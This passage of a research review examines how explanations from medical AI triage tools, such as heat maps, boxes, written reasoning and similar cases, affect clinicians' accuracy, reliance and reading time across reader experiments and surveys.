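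With the sham, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were each 2.6 points lower than when they read alone. With the standard model, their sensitivity was 20.7 points higher than with the sham, at the same specificity. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the accuracy of the suggestions, not from the extra care people may take when software monitors them.

Reading alone, the radiologists correctly identified an aneurysm in 823 of 1,400 readings (28 radiologists times 50 patients). After seeing the sham's output, they gave up 44 of those findings. They also corrected seven of the 577 readings in which they had missed the aneurysm, even though the software had missed it too.

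The radiologists resisted most of the false suggestions too. The sham wrongly flagged 60 of the 250 patients without an aneurysm, so the 28 radiologists made 1,680 readings of wrongly flagged scans. Their specificity fell by 2.6 points, which is about 180 extra false alarms. Even if all of them came from flagged scans, the flags added a false alarm in only about one in nine of those readings.

That is much better than the mammography radiologists did with altered grades, possibly because the type of advice was different. An aneurysm suggestion points to a place on a vessel, where the radiologist can see whether the wall bulges. A grade that is off by one category is a matter of degree, so nothing on the image plainly refutes it. But Shi and colleagues did not compare marked suggestions with unmarked ones, so their experiment can't show how much the marks contributed.

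The sham also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. It missed every aneurysm but classified 190 of the 300 patients (63%) correctly, because most of them had no aneurysm.

Shi and colleagues designed the sham for a larger trial, planned for 6,450 patients in 25 Chinese hospitals. In the protocol, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a junior radiologist first reads the scan unaided and enters the coordinates of any aneurysm. The software then shows only the suspected aneurysms the radiologist has not marked. The radiologist therefore forms an independent view and spends no time checking points of agreement. This works for a second opinion, but a triage flag is useful only if it arrives before the first reading.

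### Boxes and biased models on chest X-rays

Two earlier experiments with chest X-rays explain some of the later disagreement. In the first (RSNA, 2024), 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight patients with the help of a simulated AI. Its advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some doctors saw a local explanation, a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical example of the disease that the AI had supposedly learned to recognise.

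| | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better than examples when the AI was right. The small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. The doctors also accepted the AI's answer faster with a box, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. The doctors did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful than the examples, so they may not have noticed how the boxes affected their decisions.

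When the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of the final answers were also wrong. Some of these answers would have been wrong without AI, because experts had chosen the cases partly for their difficulty, but how many is unknown because nobody diagnosed the cases without AI. Expert radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so the boxes were probably tidier than a real product's.

When the AI's advice was correct, annotation boxes helped doctors who were not radiologists only if the AI's reported confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. Radiologists may not need help with an obvious pneumonia but can use a pointer to a faint one, while doctors with less training may need both the pointer and the reassurance of high confidence.

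Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps could warn clinicians about a biased model. The 457 hospital clinicians in the study diagnosed the cause of patients' sudden breathing failure from short case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that strongly favoured pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The heat maps could have exposed such a bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

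Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps, and that 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the clinicians were not radiologists, and someone who is unsure what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray can hardly tell that a heat map highlights the wrong region.

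### Too much trust or too little

Other research supports Gaube and colleagues' finding that clinicians often underuse AI. *Calibrating Reliance* covers more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. Participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by only 2 points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and rejecting good advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice.

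Economists have reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who compared radiologists' decisions with those of an ideal reasoner who weighs all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent. If a radiologist and the software both tend to miss faint bleeds, a missing flag is weaker evidence of a normal scan than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

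A radiologist may trust the AI too little when it disagrees and be too reassured when it agrees. An annotation can help with a disagreement by showing the radiologist where to look, but it does not help when the radiologist and the AI have both missed a bleed.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these errors, it is usually best to give a case to either a human or the AI rather than to a human with AI help. The Dutch proposal to let AI decide the mammograms it classifies with high confidence follows much the same logic. That condition matters because annotations are meant to correct such errors, and Gaube and colleagues did find less under-reliance with annotations.

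The experiments that found serious over-reliance, by contrast, mainly tested how readers responded to wrong advice. Pesapane and colleagues measured how often radiologists followed the AI in altered cases, and the eye-tracking study deliberately included many missed cancers. The same radiologist might both reject one in ten pieces of good advice and accept one in three pieces of bad advice. Which habit does more harm depends on how much of the advice is good.

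### When greater acceptance pays

This can be worked out for any explanation that makes clinicians more willing to accept advice. Let q be the share of advice that is right. On a yes-or-no question, a clinician gets the answer right by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = q × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − q) × (1 − share of wrong advice followed).

If an explanation changes how often clinicians follow each kind of advice, accuracy changes by

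net gain = q × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − q) × (rise in following wrong advice).

Take an explanation that makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If 80% of the advice is right, as in the head CT experiment, the net gain is

0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 5 = 3 points.

Now take the hospital where 2% of head scans contain a bleed and only 16% of flags are correct. The same explanation, shown with each flag, gives

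0.16 × 5 − 0.84 × 5 = −3.4 points.

Of the 117 flags in 1,000 scans, clinicians would accept about one more correct flag and about five more false ones. An explanation that does well in a reader study could therefore lower accuracy in an ordinary emergency department, even with the same software and clinicians.

When the software shows an explanation only with its flags, q is the positive predictive value, not the software's roughly 90% accuracy over all scans in that hospital.

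The two rises can differ. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points compared with typical examples when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. By the formula, boxes raise overall accuracy by 5 points when three-quarters of the advice is right, as in the experiment, and lower it by about 1 point when 16% is right. The gains and losses cancel out when a quarter of the advice is right.

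An explanation that lets clinicians check the advice avoids this trade-off. If a marked slice makes a radiologist 5 percentage points more likely to accept a flag on a real bleed and 5 points less likely to accept one on a harmless fleck of calcium, accuracy rises by 5 points whatever the value of q. An explanation that only persuades clinicians to accept the advice improves accuracy only if the tool is usually right, and triage flags are often wrong.

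But the formula weights both errors equally, even though a missed bleed is usually far worse than a false alarm. In the low-prevalence hospital, the persuasive explanation would still be worthwhile if missing a bleed did more than about five times as much harm as accepting a false flag (98 false flags ÷ 19 true ones ≈ 5.2). If accepting a flag only means reading the scan sooner or looking at it twice, most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off. The trade-off is less attractive if a false flag leads a doctor to stop a patient's blood thinners or arrange a transfer to another hospital.

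The software qER shows the slices containing a suspected abnormality and marks its location with an overlay. Novak and colleagues (2026) had 30 radiologists, radiographers and emergency clinicians read 150 head CTs, first alone and then, after two weeks, with qER. Sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The experiment tested the prediction and the overlay together, so the overlay may not be responsible for either change.

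About 65% of those scans were abnormal. With that mix, the clinicians' overall accuracy rose by about 2.6 percentage points. If they behaved the same way where only 2% of scans were abnormal, their accuracy would fall by more than 5 points. For every 1,000 scans, they would find one or two more abnormalities and raise about 55 more false alarms. A reader study can't show whether that is a good exchange, because it depends on what happens to the 55 patients.

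### Reading time

Manufacturers often sell triage software as a way to save time, but explanations rarely made reading faster in these experiments.

| Images | Comparison | Difference in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT | Correct annotated advice against no AI | 1.8 seconds shorter, possibly by chance |
| Brain MR angiography | AI help against no AI | 15 seconds longer |
| Mammography | Four or more AI prompts against none | 34 seconds instead of 25 |

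The annotations made little difference to how long participants took on head CTs, with a confidence interval running from a saving of 3.8 seconds to a loss of 0.2 seconds. Yesil suggests that the annotations helped participants find the bleed faster, but that they then spent the time they had saved checking whether the annotations were right. If so, the lack of a time saving is not a bad sign, since clinicians who accepted every mark without checking would have been faster.

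The second row comes from *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, in which one junior and one senior radiologist read 100 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. The software found 35 of 47 aneurysms but averaged 1.6 false positives per scan, or about 160 in total. Only 18% of its marks were correct, similar to the share of correct flags in the low-prevalence hospital. The radiologists spent the extra time without a clear benefit. The junior's sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%, which could be chance, the senior's stayed at 87%, and neither became more confident.

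On mammograms, some of the extra nine seconds may be due to the images themselves, because a breast with many suspicious spots takes longer to read even without prompts. Format also affected timing in the chest X-ray experiment, where doctors spent less time considering advice that came with a box than advice that came with a typical example.

All these figures measure the time to a finished reading, but for triage the time until someone recognises an emergency is more important. With an annotation, a radiologist could find a large bleed within seconds and phone the surgeon before reading the rest of the scan. If the full reading still took as long as before, the experiment would record no time saved.

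### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the number and kind of errors that researchers built in. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases in the head CT experiment, 25% in the one with boxes on chest X-rays and 30% in the one with heat maps on mammograms. In the eye-tracking experiment, it was wrong on nearly half the mammograms. Clinicians who see more errors may become more suspicious, so these experiments may understate over-reliance on a tool that is almost always right. The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot, as a false aneurysm is easier to rule out than a grade that is one step too high.

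Researchers also use "explainable AI" to mean quite different things. Gaube and colleagues used annotations that showed where the suspected bleed was, and the boxes on chest X-rays showed the location of suspected pneumonia. Pesapane, Jabbour and the glioma researchers used heat maps. Annotations improved decisions in both experiments when the AI was right. The benefit of heat maps ranged from large on mammograms to almost none on brain tumours. This fits the idea that clinicians benefit from having something to check, but a proper test would show clinicians both annotations and heat maps for the same cases, which none of these experiments did.

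The effect of expertise is also complicated. In an earlier chest X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that internal medicine and emergency doctors improved significantly with annotated advice. Novices in the head CT experiment found annotations especially useful, and the least experienced mammography radiologists reduced their errors the most with heat maps. Less expert readers have more to gain from good advice, but they are also worse at recognising bad advice, so these benefits could disappear if the tool is often wrong.

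The mammography study's comparison by experience had only two radiologists in each group. Each pair read 60 altered cases between them with the grade shown first. With plain AI, the juniors followed the wrong grade in 25 of these cases and the seniors in 18. One unusually trusting junior could account for the whole difference. Individual habits matter much less in the head CT experiment, with 125 participants, and the chest X-ray experiments, with 220 and 457, though each chest X-ray participant saw fewer than ten patients.

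The timing of an AI explanation may matter as much as the explanation itself. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people relied more on AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own opinion. In the mammography study, however, radiologists followed wrong grades almost as often when they saw them after a first reading as when they saw them before one.

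Finally, participants in all these experiments knew they were taking part in research. They had no patients waiting, nobody interrupted them, and their mistakes harmed no one. Most test sets also contained far more disease than clinicians see in a normal day's work. Readers who expect to find disease will probably accept flags more readily than a radiologist who has already dismissed ten false ones that day. Over-reliance on flags might therefore be rarer with real patients than in the laboratory, and under-reliance more common. Tiredness and time pressure could have the opposite effect, since accepting a flag is the quickest option for a clinician who lacks the skill to check it.

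## Reader experiments with text and similar cases

A heat map or box on a head CT shows where the suspected bleed is, but the radiologist must still judge whether it is a bleed. A written explanation can name the finding and give reasons for it, while similar cases let the clinician compare the new image with ones whose diagnosis is known. Three recent experiments tested such explanations on radiologists, primary care doctors and sonographers. The participants made diagnoses or estimates but had no queue of patients to prioritize.

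### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, and each combined a description of about 55 words with one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

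Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. Of these, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 23 saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and 30 saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each.

| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
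|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points, possibly by chance | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points, possibly by chance | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. The reasoning group also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. That extra case could account for up to 5 of the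 7.2 percentage points between the two groups.

Two further checks gave conflicting results. After the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, reasoning still raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by about two-thirds compared with a bare answer. But reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI. This second comparison is easier to interpret, but it leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. The groups were also small enough that one may have contained better radiologists.

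The differential diagnosis was most harmful when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. A triage product that listed possible reasons for a flag could have the same effect.

The quiz cases differ from triage because their descriptions often include the findings. One patient's description mentioned a mass in the right eye socket and many masses in the liver, and most of GPT-4's reasoning restated these facts and connected them. When triage software processes a scan, nobody has described it yet. The step-by-step explanations were also long, averaging 189 words. At 240 words a minute, a stroke specialist would need about 47 seconds to read one. By the estimate in the ContaCT summary, a patient with a blocked artery loses more than three days of healthy life in that time.

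Well-written explanations misled other radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, a model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a synovial sarcoma and supported the diagnosis with a persuasive description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

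The same experiment shows how much these models can depend on a human description. GPT-4o, given the images and basic clinical details, was right in 27% of cases. GPT-5 was right in 76%, but it was given radiologists' descriptions of the images. GPT-5 is also the newer model, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Even so, a high score on described images is little evidence of how well a model could explain a flag on a scan that nobody has read.

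### Lay people and primary care doctors

Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere compared text with other kinds of explanation, using photographs of skin. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, gives the full account, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The 623 lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease, with up to three guesses. Each participant judged 12 images. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 for the lay people and on about 79% for the doctors.

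Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that processes images. The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the photograph. Its text might be plausible, but it could not show what had driven that model's prediction.

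For the lay people, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text raised accuracy the most when the advice was right and lowered it the most when the advice was wrong. It improved accuracy overall because five-sixths of the advice was right. By the net-gain formula, text improves on the bare prediction only if more than about 58% of the advice is right. If clinicians responded to flags as these lay people did, text would lower accuracy by nearly 5 points compared with the bare prediction in the hospital where only 16% of flags are correct.

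The text gave too much weight to ambiguous features more often than it described things that were not in the photograph, which was rare. For one irregular but harmless mole, which the AI had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, and a lay person cannot judge how much weight to give it.

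The doctors showed a different pattern. Their first guess was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The prediction alone gave the largest gain, 25.8 points, and text the smallest, 17.7 points. Zewe therefore reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the difference between text and the prediction alone could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval for text runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the published version does not treat the difference as significant either. The experiment gives no evidence that any of the explanations improved the doctors' diagnoses more than the prediction alone did, but it is too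 small to show that text made them worse.

Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. A simpler explanation is that the doctors' accuracy was already low. They started with one image in nine right, so following bad advice would mostly replace one wrong answer with another. The lay people started at 69.7% on their easier task, so their accuracy could drop much more. A comparison with 320 medical students on the doctors' task better supports the expertise explanation, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

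Text did help the doctors judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This could be useful in urgent care, where a doctor who knows they are unsure about an X-ray can ask a radiologist before sending the patient home.

Urgent care clinicians are the users of triage software most like the doctors in this study, since both interpret images outside their specialty. The doctors also recorded whether they would refer each patient, which is closer to a triage decision than naming the disease is, but the study's main results concern the diagnosis.

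### Similar cases and the age of a fetus

A clinician can also use similar cases to judge a quantity, such as the age of a fetus. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the ultrasound study mentioned earlier. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar judged 65 images of the head in each of three rounds, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation followed the principle "this looks like that", pairing regions of the new image with similar regions of training images.

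| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days |
| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The last 1.4 days of improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanation always came in the third round. The clinicians would have done even better by copying the model.

To measure how far the advice moved people, Nicolson and colleagues used the

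weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first guesses 20 weeks, the model predicts 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight is (20 − 23) ÷ (20 − 24) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the sonographer ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. The average weight was 0.65 with the prediction and 0.71 with the explanation, but this difference could again be due to chance.

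Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare the result with a growth chart. Nobody trains them to estimate age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would on a familiar task. The closest triage task is reading a mammogram with a risk score, because the radiologist must also decide how far to move towards the model's number. A radiologist looking for blood on a head CT has much more skill of their own to use in judging the model's advice.

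The clinicians spent 19.6 seconds per image with the comparisons and 17.2 seconds without them, which is not a significant difference. Showing similar cases might therefore be fast enough for triage, at least with single images. Comparing whole stacks of CT slices would take longer.

The choice of cases also matters. In the skin experiment, all three similar images carried the AI's predicted diagnosis, so they could only support it. For a flagged head CT, the software could instead show past bleeds beside past false flags, such as flecks of calcium, so that the radiologist could see which the new scan resembles more. Neither experiment tested such a balanced set.

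### Why the same explanation helps some people and not others

Results in the ultrasound study varied widely around the average for the ten clinicians. Six had smaller errors with the explanation than with the prediction alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four had larger errors, by up to 4.6 days. One of those who improved most wrote that it was useful to see which area the model was using. Another clinician found the heat maps and boxes "very confusing". A third lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions, and that clinician's error grew by 4.4 days.

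Some of this spread is noise. If a clinician's error varies by about 15 days from image to image, the average over 65 images has a standard error of roughly 2 days, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.6 days. By this rough estimate, changes of up to about 5 days could be due to chance. The three largest improvements are bigger than that, but none of the declines are. The study therefore gives better evidence that explanations helped some clinicians than that they harmed others.

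Two of the ten clinicians agreed with every prediction before they saw an explanation, so it could not raise their agreement. The other clinicians' agreement with the predictions varied widely. One clinician's rose from 49% to 98% with the explanation, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The only useful indicator was whether clinicians said afterwards that the explanations had helped, as those who did tended to have improved. This indicator was imperfect, since the clinician whose error grew most called it "interesting" to see how the AI reached its answer. A hospital could not tell from job titles who would benefit, but it could test each clinician on past cases with known answers, with and without the explanation.

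Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential to AI if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Deferential lay people had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The researchers infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

Some of this pattern comes from the definition, which also classes people as deferential if they ignore the AI and get the hard images wrong on their own. This matters most for the doctors. A doctor with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would miss two in a row 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 0.78). If the AI was wrong on those two images, the doctor would look deferential without having followed it.

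The researchers also disagree about how to handle such differences. Xu and colleagues propose software that adapts to the user, for example by asking a very deferential person to state their confidence before finishing. Nicolson and colleagues would first look for explanations that affect most clinicians in the same way, perhaps by linking them to diagnostic guidelines or teaching people how to use them. The second approach suits triage better because several clinicians may handle the same flag in one night, and adaptive software would show each of them a different version of it.

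### Judgement first or advice first

If an explanation can replace a clinician's own thinking, one possible remedy is to have the clinician answer first. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see the AI's advice either before or after their first answer. Everyone answered twice, and those who saw the advice first reconsidered their answer after the advice had disappeared.

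Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and for doctors. Showing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, but this was not statistically significant. Among doctors who saw text, the share rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this increase as a weak point in the doctors' resistance to bad advice. It may be one, but the 153 doctors were spread over eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference also works poorly for this task.

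Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the order more closely with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results together with the image. The other had to enter provisional answers before seeing the results.

The vets who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers afterwards, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing first did not take longer overall. The order made very little difference for life-threatening findings. If the same holds for doctors reading human scans, the order may matter least for the large bleeds and other emergencies that triage software is meant to find.

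The mammography study with altered grades also found little difference between the two orders. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, its researchers still recommend that radiologists first read the images without AI and record their impression before seeing the AI's result. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards.

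These positions are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. If so, in the hospital where 84% of flags are false, looking at the image before seeing the AI's result should prevent more mistakes than it causes, though some of those it causes would be missed bleeds.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms after seeing the opinion of a first reader, either a person or an AI. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

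### When the flag comes first

The label on a triage flag can affect the reading of a scan before anyone opens the image, because the flag arrives first. This happened in Germany's breast screening programme, where the worklist showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how some radiologists read those examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

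Triage software could move a scan up the list without showing why, let the radiologist record a first impression, and only then reveal the flag and the marked slice. Hiding the flags would also hide their absence, which matters because radiologists in the eye-tracking study found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. Radiologists could still infer something from a scan's position, since a scan that has been moved up is more likely to be abnormal, but scans also move up for other reasons, such as an urgent request from the emergency doctor.

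After a silent move, the radiologist has to search the scan without a pointer. Finding a large bleed this way might take a minute or two longer than with a marked slice, which could lead them to it in a few seconds. A hospital could accept that delay when the radiologist starts on the scan at once, but avoid it for findings that need the most urgent treatment.

This design doesn't work when the software alerts a stroke specialist, because the specialist would not look at the scan without the message. The message has to name the suspected blockage, but the specialist could still look at the preview before opening any explanation. Looking first is easier in urgent care, because a wrist X-ray takes little time to examine and NICE already suggests that clinicians read it before they see the software's result. The danger there is that people stick to their first answer, as Fogliato and colleagues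 found, so a nurse who has decided that a wrist is not broken may need more than a flag to reconsider.

Clinicians can safely see some information before their first reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did. A triage product could show the reason for the scan and the patient's symptoms without revealing its own result.

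The software could wait to explain its result until the clinician disagrees with it. Xu and colleagues suggest giving a short reason in routine cases and more detail, such as similar images or conflicting features, when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. For a head CT, the software could show the marked slice only when the radiologist has found no bleed on a flagged scan.

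## What clinicians say they need

Reader experiments measure whether an explanation changes decisions, but surveys and interviews can show which explanations clinicians would choose and why, and what bothers them about their current software. Clinicians who have never used a triage tool mostly ask for reasons for its output and proof that it works, while those who use one complain first about false alarms and late results.

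### Before the tool arrives

In early 2024, researchers at King's College London asked 133 British clinicians about software that would sort brain MRI scans into normal and abnormal, so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones sooner. Ward reports in *How do clinicians perceive use of AI to triage brain MRI?* that the group consisted of 55 neuroradiologists, 41 general radiologists and 37 neurologists, and that 61% had never used AI in their practice. Only 18% felt confident that AI tools could support them effectively. Even so, 71% preferred AI triage to the current system, in which hospitals typically report scans in date order within groups such as urgent and non-urgent.

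The researchers then gave the clinicians heat maps and details of the model's training and performance, and asked whether this affected their earlier answers. Half said it made them more positive. The number of training and validation cases, the model's performance and its validation on unseen data each raised confidence. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Survey Explores Radiologist and Neurologist Comfort Level with AI Triage* reports that the heat map raised confidence for 60% of the clinicians. Overall, 82% thought it was important for the tool to give its reasoning.

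These percentages show how many clinicians felt more confident, but not how much more. The clinicians also didn't have to diagnose anything with the heat maps, so they had little chance to discover that a coloured patch doesn't show what the model has detected, which frustrated the neurosurgeons in the glioma study.

Many clinicians would be comfortable with AI triage without a radiologist's input. Ward puts the share at 47%, and Diagnostic Imaging puts it at 58%. They could accept this and still want explanations, since a radiologist would eventually read every scan. Neurologists had less confidence than neuroradiologists in the tool's ability to prioritise scans, perhaps because they had seen less of such software or worried less about backlogs. Consultants in their first five years were more willing than other consultants to accept the tool's risks.

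Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked 26 radiologists and 20 residents what would make a model explainable. Most wanted explanations to help them trust the model. Other common reasons were to check which features determined the output and to express a degree of certainty in the report. The table compares radiologists with more than ten years of experience with the residents.

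| | Senior radiologists (about 14) | Residents (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Want the model to focus on relevant image features | 86% | 70% |
| Want heat maps | 79% | 65% |
| Want standard radiological terms and scores | 86% | 0% |
| Worry about bias in the data or training | 86% | 45% |

The third row refers to systems such as BI-RADS for mammograms. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to explain because residents learn the same systems. Some residents may not have recognised the option's name. Counterfactual images were the least popular choice, at 33%.

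Some of the answers seem to conflict. Of the 46 participants, 42 said explainability was necessary for trust, yet most also said that an unexplained model could have a place in their workflow if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. They may be willing to use a tool they don't fully trust as long as they read the scan themselves. Some may also have agreed with both statements because people tend to agree with any reasonable statement in a questionnaire. The participants ranked performance first among the things they look at in a model's output, followed by the model's confidence and then the quality of its explanation.

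The radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* put even more weight on proof. They wanted scientific validation, assessment by an independent body, and a chance to test the software themselves on "thousands and thousands of mammograms". Even then, they would put their own opinion first.

### Complex decisions and junior staff

How much explanation clinicians want may depend on the decision. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The software uses vital signs and records, not images, but its alerts, like triage flags, require someone to decide whether to go and look.

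Six of the 14 said that the need for explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition or the decision is. One nurse thought a recommendation about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which can resemble another lung disease. A senior doctor would trust the software to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. By that reasoning, a flag that only moves a scan up the worklist needs little explanation, much less than one that helps a nurse decide whether to send a patient home.

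Two of the 14 also mentioned clinicians' level of experience, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff benefit more from explanations. The evidence for this is thin, because the quotation they give comes from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues, and only three participants were junior. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, where people answered for themselves, senior radiologists wanted a broader range of explanations than residents did. Juniors may still need more help, since they may not ask for everything they need.

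Rahman and colleagues also showed the participants two explanations that gave different reasons for the same correct alert. The participants didn't mind much, because either explanation would have sent them to examine the patient. Six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians get to know a tool. This is plausible, but none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop.

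### Living with false alarms

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who already had such experience. They worked for a national teleradiology practice, which reads scans remotely for many hospitals. Their software, CINA, checks head CTs for bleeding. It gave them an overlay on the scan, unlike BriefCase, which gives an unmarked preview. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

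| | All (65) | Neuroradiologists (23) | Others (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% | 0% | 4.8% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% | 52.2% | 23.8% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess myself | 30.8% | 17.4% | 38.1% |
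| I would recommend keeping the tool | 29.2% | 21.7% | 33.3% |

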